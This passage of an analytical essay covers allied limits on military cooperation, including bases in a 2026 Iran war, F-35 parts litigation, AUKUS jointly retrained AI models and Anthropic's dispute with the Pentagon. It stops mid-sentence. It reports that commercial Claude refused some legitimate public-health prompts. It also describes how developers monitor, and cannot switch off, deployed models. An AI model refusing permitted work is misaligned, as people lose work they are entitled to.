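When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, several European governments restricted American forces without waiting for a court ruling. A research paper for the Bundestag, the German parliament, reports that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, hinted that the attacks might be unlawful. He let the Americans use British bases in the region only to defend countries that Iran had attacked even though they had taken no part in the war.

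*For 13 years 4 German governments have turned a blind eye* (2026), an article on a blog critical of the German government, reports that Britain, France and Spain barred American military aircraft, partly or for long periods, from overflights or stopovers connected with the war. Italy reportedly limited the use of its base at Sigonella in Sicily for a while. Germany refused to impose any restrictions on Ramstein.

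A host can enforce a ban on overflights fairly easily, because its air traffic controllers see the aircraft. A ban that covers only flights connected with one war is harder to enforce, because a transport plane may land in a third country first, and the host then depends on what the Americans say about its final destination.

The British condition was even harder to verify, because it concerned the purpose of a mission. British staff at a base can see which aircraft leave and what they carry, but the target is in the American orders, which Britain sees only if the Americans share them. Even if Britain saw the orders, the two governments could disagree about the word "defensive". Euronews (2026) reported that Iran fired 600 to 700 missiles in the opening days and that Israel claimed to have destroyed more than 300 mobile launchers. Destroying a launcher protects the Gulf states within its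 range, but it also clears the way for the next wave of bombers. A large part of an air campaign could therefore be described as defensive.

None of these restrictions stopped the campaign. They may have forced aircraft to take longer routes or refuel more often, but no government appears to have published figures on the effect. The Americans had aircraft carriers and other hosts, so each refusal mostly denied them the use of one country's territory, much as a national caveat denies a coalition the use of one country's jets.

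A German condition on the relay at Ramstein could have had more effect on drone operations, at least at first, because the pilots need a relay. The Intercept has reported that the United States planned a second station at Sigonella as a backup. If that station works, Germany and Italy would both have to object to have the same effect.

The legal risk for a host was also greater in the Iran war than in Yemen, because the main question was whether the war was lawful at all. Yemen's government had consented to the strikes, so the dispute there was about how the Americans chose their targets. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, a state itself commits aggression if it allows another state to use its territory for an act of aggression against a third. According to the critical blog, three research papers commissioned by the Bundestag concluded that the attacks on Iran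 were illegal and that Germany might be complicit because it tolerated the use of Ramstein.

An illegal war would not automatically satisfy the Constitutional Court's second condition, which concerns human rights and the rules that protect life during a conflict. A claimant could try to connect the two by citing the UN Human Rights Committee's view that killings in a war of aggression violate the right to life. If a German court agreed, a single decision to go to war might amount to a systematic violation. But the German government could again reply that its ally's justification was tenable.

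### Withholding intelligence

A state can withhold intelligence more easily than a base, because it does not have to remove anyone or renegotiate a treaty. In September 2025 the United States began destroying boats in the Caribbean that it suspected of carrying drugs. In November CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected smuggling boats more than a month earlier, because it considered the strikes illegal and did not want to be complicit.

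Britain had objected to a change in how the United States used British intelligence. For years it had helped the Americans find suspected drug-smuggling boats, partly with intelligence assets in its Caribbean territories. The US Coast Guard then stopped the boats, arrested the crews and seized the drugs. Once the Americans started bombing the boats, reporting a boat's position could lead to the deaths of everyone on board.

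The British government would not comment on intelligence matters, so the exact condition it set is not public. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the story false and said that nothing had impeded the operation. The strikes continued and had killed more than a hundred people by the end of the year. If the report is right, Britain could be sure it was sending nothing new, but it could not take back the intelligence it had already sent or stop the Americans from using it to learn about smugglers' routes.

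The British government probably did not act out of fear of its own courts. In 2014 the English Court of Appeal refused to hear a claim by Noor Khan, a Pakistani whose father died in an American drone strike in 2011. He argued that British officials who passed on intelligence for such strikes might be committing a crime. The judges said they could not decide this without condemning the acts of the United States. German judges do not accept that limit. The Leipzig court said that state immunity did not prevent it from examining an ally's conduct as a preliminary question in a case against Germany. However, its other requirements made that examination very hard to complete.

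CNN reported that Canada had chosen a narrower limit. It kept working with the US Coast Guard against smuggling but told Washington that it did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes. This preserves the older cooperation but relies entirely on the Americans to keep the two uses separate. Canada would find a breach very hard to detect, because the wreck of a boat does not show whose intelligence was used to target it.

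## Jointly developed systems: the F-35 and AI models shared under AUKUS

A state that gives an ally intelligence can stop sending more, but a state that helped build a system will find it harder to refuse, because its parts or data are already in a product that other states own and use. Britain and the Netherlands faced this problem with the F-35 fighter when their supplies to Israel were challenged. Australia, Britain and the United States may face it with the AI models they are developing together under AUKUS, their defence partnership.

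### How the F-35 parts pool works

Eight partner nations build the F-35. Their factories send components to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, and to a Global Spares Pool that keeps finished aircraft flying. *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (Males and Steyn, 2025), the English High Court's judgment on British exports, describes Britain as the largest contributor after the United States. Britain is the only supplier of many components essential to flying the aircraft. Israel is a customer rather than a partner, but it may also draw spare parts from the pool.

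A part has no particular user when it enters the pool, so the country that made it generally cannot tell whose aircraft it will end up in. Any new F-35 that Israel receives will contain British components, but a spare part it draws from the pool may or may not be British.

The Netherlands also hosts one of the programme's warehouses, at Woensdrecht air base. DutchNews.nl (2025) reports that the parts stored there belong to the United States but cannot leave the country without Dutch permission. The shipper knows where each crate from Woensdrecht is going, which is the main reason the Netherlands could stop deliveries to Israel while Britain said it could not.

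### The Dutch case

In 2016 the Dutch trade minister issued a general licence for F-35 parts with no end date. Opinio Juris' *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (2025) explains that the licence allowed deliveries to Israel without a separate licence for each one, though foreign policy or security considerations could rule out its further use. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and Israel's response in Gaza, the minister reviewed the licence and left it unchanged.

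Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum, three Dutch organisations, went to court. They lost at first, but on 12 February 2024 the appeal court in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use its F-35s in serious violations of humanitarian law. It gave the state seven days to stop the deliveries.

The government had argued that a refusal would damage its relations with Israel and the United States, according to IRW, a research project on remote warfare at Utrecht University. WorldECR (2025) reports that the government also said a ban would be meaningless because the Americans would deliver the parts anyway. This was plausible, since the Americans owned the parts. But by that reasoning, no member of a pool would ever have to refuse a delivery, because another member could always make it instead.

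The government complied with the order but looked for ways around it. Joop's *Rutte zoekt naar geitenpaadjes om door te gaan met verboden wapenleveringen* (2024), a hostile opinion piece, relays a report by the broadcaster NOS that the defence ministry wanted diplomats to consider alternative routes through other countries. The appeal court had also left open that, if Israel were at war with other countries or armed groups in the region, the Netherlands could in principle license parts on condition that Israel did not use its F-35s in Gaza. After Iran attacked Israel in 2024, the Dutch government told parliament that such a war had begun. However, the same jet can fly to Iran one day and over Gaza the next, so the Netherlands would have had to rely on Israel's word. Israel was still excluded from the licence when the Supreme Court ruled.

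The Supreme Court of the Netherlands gave that judgment on 3 October 2025. According to its summary, *Minister must perform reassessment of licence to export F-35 parts to Israel* (2025), a minister may reassess a licence when circumstances change but does not have to. Once he does, he must apply the criteria in the Arms Trade Treaty and the EU's common rules on arms exports. If he finds a clear risk that the recipient will use the goods in serious violations, he may not let the exports continue. The minister had not applied that test in 2023, but the appeal court was wrong to apply it for him. The Supreme Court therefore sent the decision back to the minister and gave him six weeks to reassess the licence.

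The Dutch government read the judgment as excluding wider foreign-policy interests from the test. On that reading, the argument about relations with Washington no longer counts once a reassessment has started. The weakness is that a minister who does not reopen a licence never has to apply the test. *De Hoge Raad over de F-35-uitvoer naar Israël*, a Dutch academic commentary, treats the validity of open-ended licences in multinational defence projects as one of the fundamental questions the case raised.

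The reassessment left Israel excluded. In the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), a letter of 14 November, ministers said that the ceasefire of 10 October was too recent for a firm judgment and promised another review within six months. The government does not appear to have published the result of that review.

According to the same letter, exports to other F-35 countries were unaffected. Dutch factories can therefore still supply the programme, and some of their parts may reach Israel in aircraft assembled elsewhere.

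### Britain's exemption for F-35 parts

In September 2024 the British government suspended export licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. The foreign secretary had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law and that there was a clear risk of serious violations. Britain's published criteria rule out a licence after such a finding, but the government exempted F-35 components from the suspension unless it could identify them as going to Israel.

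The exemption rested on advice from the defence secretary. He said that Britain could not stop supplying Israel without also stopping supplies to everyone else, because of how the partners had set up the programme in a memorandum of understanding. Even a brief interruption would disrupt the partners' aircraft and, in his view, have a profound effect on international peace and security.

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption but did not dispute the programme's importance. It argued that Britain should have tried to persuade the other partners to stop supplying Israel. Males and Steyn found that the government had considered this and rationally rejected it because it saw no realistic prospect of success.

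The claim that Britain could not exclude one customer is the most important step in the argument and the hardest to check. The government did not disclose the memorandum in open court, and the judges heard the detailed reasons in closed session. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Britain had promised to supply every user, whether the pool had no practical way of separating stock, or whether the United States would have refused.

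On 30 June 2025 the judges denied Al-Haq permission for a judicial review. GDN Online's *Court rejects NGO’s challenge over F-35 parts to Israel* quotes them as saying that the minister faced a "blunt choice" between the exemption and leaving the programme. According to Al-Monitor (2025), they held that this choice belonged to ministers who answer to Parliament. The IBA's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful* reports that they also declined to decide whether the exports complied with international law. Al-Haq had argued, among other things, that the Geneva Conventions oblige Britain to make Israel respect them. The judges observed that any such duty would bind the other partners too, so an English ruling would also have concerned those countries.

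The Court of Appeal refused Al-Haq permission to appeal on 12 November, according to the court's press summary, *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025). Two of the three grounds failed because the minister had openly set aside the export criteria when he made the exemption, so he could not have misapplied them.

By the end of 2025 the Netherlands and the UK had almost the same policy. Neither would send F-35 parts directly to Israel, but both kept supplying the common programme. Dutch judges treated the clear-risk test as binding on a minister who had chosen to reassess, whatever the consequences for the alliance, while in England the test was guidance that a minister could depart from. In both countries, as in the German case over Ramstein, judges left the assessment of the ally's conduct to the government. Neither case was about compensation for people in Gaza.

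Britain had some leverage because it alone makes parts that every F-35 needs, but it could only use it against all users at once. To target a particular customer, it would have needed a right to exclude that customer, and the time to ask for one was when the partners were negotiating the memorandum.

### What the AUKUS partners share

AUKUS, formed in 2021, is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but its Pillar II covers other technology, including AI. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States tested jointly developed AI models at Upavon in England in April 2023. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2023), they exchanged models, ran them on one another's drones for a surveillance mission and retrained some of the models in flight. TWZ's *Drone Swarms Got Targeting System Updates In Flight In Recent AUKUS Demo* describes the software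 as finding and tracking enemy targets automatically.

Late that year the partners tested AI on British and American ground robots in South Australia, to see whether the vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected under hostile conditions (Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024)). The UK government says that in a later trial, several drones from each country flew together while a joint team retrained models and loaded them onto the aircraft.

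Before these trials, each country trained separate models on its own data for its own machines, according to Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official quoted in GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous AI-enabled sensing systems*. The partners can now use any combination of data, models, algorithms and vehicles. A British drone might therefore run an Australian model that Americans have retrained.

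The best-documented use is in submarine hunting. During the Talisman Sabre exercise in 2025, the partners ran jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft for the first time, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*. The software analyses sound from all three countries' sonobuoys (floating listening devices) and helps crews find submarines faster. A wing commander called the AI "a helper, not a decider" in the department's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025).

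Other work was still experimental in 2026. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) reports that in June soldiers from the three countries programmed drone swarms that picked out targets on their own in woodland on Salisbury Plain. The partners also tested undersea vehicles near Hawaii in July. None of the published accounts describes a jointly trained model choosing targets in combat.

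### Three states, three reviews

Article 36, the weapons-review rule in Additional Protocol I, requires Australia and Britain to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins when a state studies or develops a weapon and also covers purchases. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries carry out reviews.

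The United States has not joined the protocol and does not accept Article 36 as customary law. It reviews weapons under its own policy, which army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. American lawyers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. They may then recommend restrictions on its use.

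An American approval is not enough for Australia or Britain, because Article 36 refers to every rule that binds the reviewing state, and both are bound by treaties that the United States has not joined. In the Lieber Institute's *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS* (2025), the lawyer Davit Khachatryan calls the duty to review non-delegable and says that an imported weapon becomes "new" again for each state that buys it. He also writes that American software may be allowed to proceed if the supervising pilot does not veto an attack within a set time, while British doctrine expects a person to confirm an autonomous strike on a fleeting target. The same model could therefore pass a British review if it is set to wait for confirmation and fail if it is set to proceed without a veto.

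Some shared models may not get a review. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja point out in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that surveillance software does not clearly count as a weapon. They favour asking what the software does and whether the law regulates that function. This seems the better approach for the submarine-hunting model, since a P-8A carries torpedoes and its crew may attack what the software helps them find.

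### Why retraining reopens the question

An image-recognition model stores what it has learned as numbers called weights. During training, software compares the model's answers with labelled examples and adjusts the weights to reduce errors. A model usually has no separate group of weights for tanks, so retraining it to recognise a new kind of tank also changes weights it uses for tractors and ambulances. It may then get worse at telling them apart. A legal review completed before the retraining relies on tests of the old weights, so its findings may not hold for the retrained model.

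US Army policy requires a new review when soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects. McKee and Colclough discuss a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks to confuse targeting software, and troops need an update within hours. They say the army should decide when retraining requires a new review, but they do not specify this themselves. One of their proposals is that headquarters review the basic system and legal staff in the theatre of war review the changes.

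Even that would be too slow for a model that is retrained in flight, as some were at Upavon. Lawyers would have to approve the retraining procedure in advance, including limits on what it may change and tests that each new version must pass before it replaces the old one. The Upavon mission was surveillance, so legal approval was less pressing than it would be for an armed drone.

### A model that comes back changed

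Suppose Australia approves a model that marks military vehicles in drone video, on condition that an analyst checks every mark. In tests, the model wrongly marks one civilian vehicle in a hundred. The enemy then starts covering its tanks with tarpaulins, and the model finds only 70 per cent of them. American forces have footage of the disguised tanks, so Australia gives them the model. They retrain it, return it and report that its accuracy has risen from 73 to 97 per cent.

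The figures are correct, but the Americans tested the model on 900 tanks and only 100 civilian vehicles. The old version found 630 of the tanks and correctly ignored 99 of the civilian vehicles, which makes 729 right answers in 1,000. The new one finds 873 and ignores 96, which makes 969. It now wrongly marks four civilian vehicles in a hundred, because lorries have tarpaulins too. That hardly affects the score in a test where nine vehicles out of ten are tanks. In the district where Australia flies, a drone might see 20 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles a day:

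| In one day | Approved model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks marked, out of 20 | 14 | 19 |
| Civilian vehicles marked, out of 2,000 | 20 | 80 |
| Marks for the analyst to check | 34 | 99 |

Australia might still want the new version, which misses far fewer tanks. But its analyst now has almost three times as many marks to check, and about four in five of them are civilian vehicles. The condition that made the original approval reasonable has become harder to meet, though nobody has changed it. Before relying on that approval, Australia would need to know:

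- exactly which version came back, and whether anything besides the weights changed, such as the confidence level at which the software marks a vehicle
- where the Americans filmed the new footage, with what sensors and in what conditions
- who labelled the footage, and what they counted as a military vehicle
- how the new version performs on Australia's original test images, with separate error rates for lorries, buses and ambulances
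- whether American lawyers reviewed it, and what restrictions they recommended
- whether the model will go on changing in use, and who can change it.

The labels are easy to overlook. If American staff had labelled an armed group's fuel lorries as military, the model would return with the broader American view of economic targets built into its weights. Australia's written restrictions would be unchanged, but its software would nominate targets that those restrictions forbid.

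Khachatryan warns that developers guard their weights as trade secrets and that American export controls can stop allied lawyers from examining the code. Access may be easier within AUKUS. In 2024 Washington exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain from licensing, and all three countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, unlike the Netherlands in the Hawija case. But the exemption does not require the Americans to share their footage.

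If Australia does not get answers, it can refuse the update and keep using its old copy. A partner in the F-35 has no equivalent option, because it cannot copy a spare part. But Australia cannot recall the copy it gave away or remove the effect of its own data from the new version. NATO members would have the same problem with the Maven Smart System. If the United States installed the model on aircraft for another customer, Australia would be in Britain's position over the F-35, but worse off in one respect, because nobody could identify the Australian share of a set of weights the way Britain can identify a tail section as British.

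Keeping an old version will also get harder as the three fleets become more integrated. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year’s successes* (2026) sets out plans for a shared approach to command-and-control software and a common baseline for autonomous equipment. If a state then declined an update, its drones might no longer work properly with its partners' drones. The plans also include a joint test environment, according to Ocean News' *AUKUS Nations to Build on Uncrewed and Autonomous Technology Successes from 2025*. If each country could rerun its own tests there on every new version, it would learn much of what it needs to know without seeing its partners' secret footage.

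### What is not public about liability

The three governments do not appear to have published any terms on who pays when a jointly trained model causes harm. For submarines, a treaty signed in 2024 commits Australia to indemnify Britain and the United States against losses from nuclear risks connected with the material and equipment it receives. Outsiders do not know whether a country that retrains a model promises anything about its quality, or whether the partners have waived claims against each other, must hand over training records after an accident, or must warn each other of errors they discover. NATO's formula for sharing claims would not settle the matter, since Australia is not a member.

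Unless the partners agree on special terms, the ordinary rules on aid or assistance apply. A country that had retrained a partner's model could then share responsibility for an unlawful strike only if it knew enough about what would happen. This could discourage the openness that weapons reviews need, because a country that measures its model's errors and shares the results also creates evidence of what it knew.

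## A developer's limits on military use: Claude, Palantir and the Pentagon

A state that sets a limit in a coalition usually restricts its own forces, bases or supplies. Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, tried to restrict how the US military used a product it already had. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, rejected two of the company's limits in early 2026 and then tried to shut it out of government work. A federal judge in California has ruled that this attempt was unlawful, but an appeal court in Washington has upheld the company's exclusion from Pentagon systems under a different statute.

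### How Claude reached classified systems

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. That November Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to run Claude in Palantir's software on Amazon servers cleared for secret data. In March 2025 the military started using Claude Gov, models that Anthropic made for national security customers, again through partner companies. By spring 2026 the military mainly used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which NATO has also bought, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026).

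Anthropic wrote a looser usage policy for this work than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The partner companies agreed to the policy. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts and is the fullest public account of what the parties could see and stop.

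| Party | Terms it worked under | What it could see | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the developer | Its own usage policy, which it could enforce only as a contract | Feedback from customers, but no prompts | Nothing once the military had a model, though it could withhold the next one |
| Amazon, the cloud host | Contracts that are not public | Cloud hosts test new models; the rest is not public | Not public |
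| Palantir, the software supplier | Anthropic's usage policy and its own contract with the Pentagon | Not public | Not public |
| The Pentagon, the user | US law, its own directives and the limits attached to its suppliers' services | Its own prompts and results | Any use, and the installation of any new model |

Claude Gov's monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the software could not block a request. Once a model was on a classified system, Anthropic could not change it or switch it off. The company would have learned of a breach only if someone had told it. Canada is in much the same position when it asks the United States not to use Canadian intelligence to target boats.

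Anthropic could also train a model to refuse some requests. Such refusals work without anyone watching, but they may also block people who have a good reason to ask. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners had to fix this so that the agency could do its work.

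### From "any lawful use" to a ban

In autumn 2025 Anthropic was negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

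Six days earlier, American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that they had used Claude in the operation, through Palantir. Claude's role is not public. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, later complained that one of its executives had questioned a software supplier about the use of Claude in an operation. Press reports identified the operation as the Maduro raid and the supplier as Palantir, though Lin's order names neither.

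Lin noted that the government's records did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use of Claude, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. If the operation was the Maduro raid, it probably did not count as autonomous warfare under the usage policy, because soldiers carried it out.

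Amodei argued in emails to Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. The company also feared that Claude might collect more than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable.

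Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

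The next afternoon President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred every firm that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The military itself would keep using Claude for up to six months.

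Formal designations followed in early March under two statutes. The first, from 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if an adversary might sabotage them. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic (2026) treated the designations as separate decisions in its appeal brief and challenged them in different courts.

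Negotiations and the use of Claude both continued for a time after Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". By then the United States had been at war with Iran for five days. The Washington Examiner cites a Washington Post report that Claude identified and prioritised targets for American forces, which struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. This use was within Anthropic's limits as long as people decided on the attacks.

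### What the two courts decided

Lin suspended the ban on 26 March and struck most of it down on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no notice or chance to reply. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the 2010 statute, which she read as covering secret sabotage, not an open disagreement about contract terms.

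The government changed its argument during the case. Michael's four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it lacked the access to do either, and the government did not contest this. Government lawyers then argued that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. The lawyers also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

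Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. MeriTalk reports that by June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to competitors, including OpenAI and Google. In early September Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. The designation under the 2018 act was indeed still in force.

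The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was reviewing that designation and gave far more weight to the Pentagon's judgment. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as contrasting a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial control over how the military obtains AI in wartime.

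On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued presence in its systems was a risk covered by the act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He thought it was the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", Whitford reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026).

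The majority's reading of the act has drawn criticism. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress's words described different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might make them a supply-chain risk.

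The rulings apply different statutes, but they conflict on the Constitution. Lin found violations of the company's rights, while the D.C. majority found that the secretary had respected every constitutional limit. On 13 October, Anthropic cited the conflict between the courts when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the D.C. ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

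The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which that court had reversed rulings for the executive. The Ninth Circuit, a separate appeal court, has paused the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction at both sides' request to wait for the D.C. ruling. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was also expected to appeal against Lin's final judgment.

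For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Anthropic never accepted the Pentagon's terms, but it told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is buying models from firms that accept all lawful uses, much as a coalition reassigns a mission after a red card.

### Whether a supplier should have a veto

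The most practical reason to deny suppliers a veto is planning. An officer who builds an operation around a model has to know beforehand that it will be available. "Mass surveillance" has no fixed meaning, so the supplier and the officer might disagree about what it covers in the middle of a war. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. With a dozen suppliers and a dozen usage policies, the military would need a caveat matrix written by companies. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company supplying a critical system while keeping control over its lawful uses.

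A second argument is that elected officials should set the limits on military use. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can pass stricter laws on weapons or surveillance, but nobody elected Amodei. A company with different views might use the same power to block an operation that most voters supported. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that after the April ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

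According to *Judge* (Huamani, 2026), government lawyers added that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware. If so, the Pentagon has to rely on its suppliers' good faith, and it may reasonably avoid a supplier that objects to its plans.

Anthropic's best reply is that a developer knows more than its customer about how its model fails. An aircraft maker can set a maximum load without taking command of the air force. A company is also normally free to decide what it sells. The Pentagon had used Claude under these restrictions for about two years and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance in that time. The argument from democracy also depends on elected officials having made rules for the uses in dispute, but no American law requires a person to approve each attack, and much of the law on surveillance is older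 than the technology. A supplier's refusal at least makes the disagreement public while Congress can still act.

Much of the government's case is a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude, and Lin left it free to make that choice. But the case hardly justifies forbidding a military caterer to use Claude for its accounts. The fear of interrupted operations was also exaggerated, because Anthropic could do little more than complain that the contract had been broken or refuse to supply the next model. The real-time call Michael described would have given Anthropic more power, if his account is accurate.

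Anthropic has a stronger case for its limits on weapons than for its limits on surveillance, because its engineers can test how often Claude misidentifies a target. Whether the government should analyse Americans' data in bulk is mainly a political question, and an AI company has no special knowledge of it.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, the day of the ban. It announced that its models would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes decisions automatically. However, the contract wording it published allows all lawful purposes, and rules out independent control of autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the Pentagon's directive does not require human approval of each attack, OpenAI's limit is narrower than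 Anthropic's. OpenAI has said that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so that a later change in policy would not loosen the limit.

OpenAI relies more on technical controls. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* explains that OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices. OpenAI also runs classifiers, programs that check how people use a model, and can update them. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* argues that these measures make its limits more enforceable than those in Anthropic's original contract.

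OpenAI is probably right about enforcement, since Anthropic had no way to check what the military did with Claude. But keeping a model in the cloud is only a partial safeguard, because a model in a data centre can still send a target to a drone by radio. In a memorandum that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". The agreement may also not cover every way of accessing the models, as the military can reach some through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

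The Pentagon therefore punished Anthropic, which could not interfere with military operations, and accepted OpenAI, which had kept some technical means of doing so. This makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon was mainly concerned about interference. The government could reply that OpenAI had agreed to let the law decide what was permissible, whereas Anthropic wanted limits beyond those set by law. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

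In September 2026 a dispute began over how much OpenAI had conceded. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes contract documents that the site obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. One required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models" for national security. It defined these models as having "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to that version of the contract.

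OpenAI denied it, and a spokesperson said that the passage came from an earlier draft whose wording the company had rejected. The Pentagon's replies were less consistent. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that the document was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesperson eventually said that the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

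The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the documents it received was marked as a draft. The agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the Pentagon blacked out the text. The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused, but only the full contract could show whether OpenAI ever promised one.

### Who would answer for a wrongful death

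Suppose Claude, running in Maven, misreads intelligence reports and labels a building an enemy command post. An officer approves the strike, but the building is a clinic. If the strike broke the law of armed conflict, the United States is responsible, because its officers' acts are its own. Anthropic's usage policy does not change this, but the company's warnings might matter as evidence. If the Pentagon had let Claude choose and attack targets by itself, Amodei's emails would show that the Pentagon knew of the danger, which would help prove that it had not taken feasible precautions.

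As with the Patriot shoot-down, the exclusion for combat claims would almost certainly defeat a suit by the families against the US government. Separately, the Supreme Court held in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that American soldiers cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. Injured soldiers and bereaved families therefore often sue contractors, and most of the law on contractors' liability comes from these cases.

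David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned in 1983 after his aircraft crashed into the sea off Virginia. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

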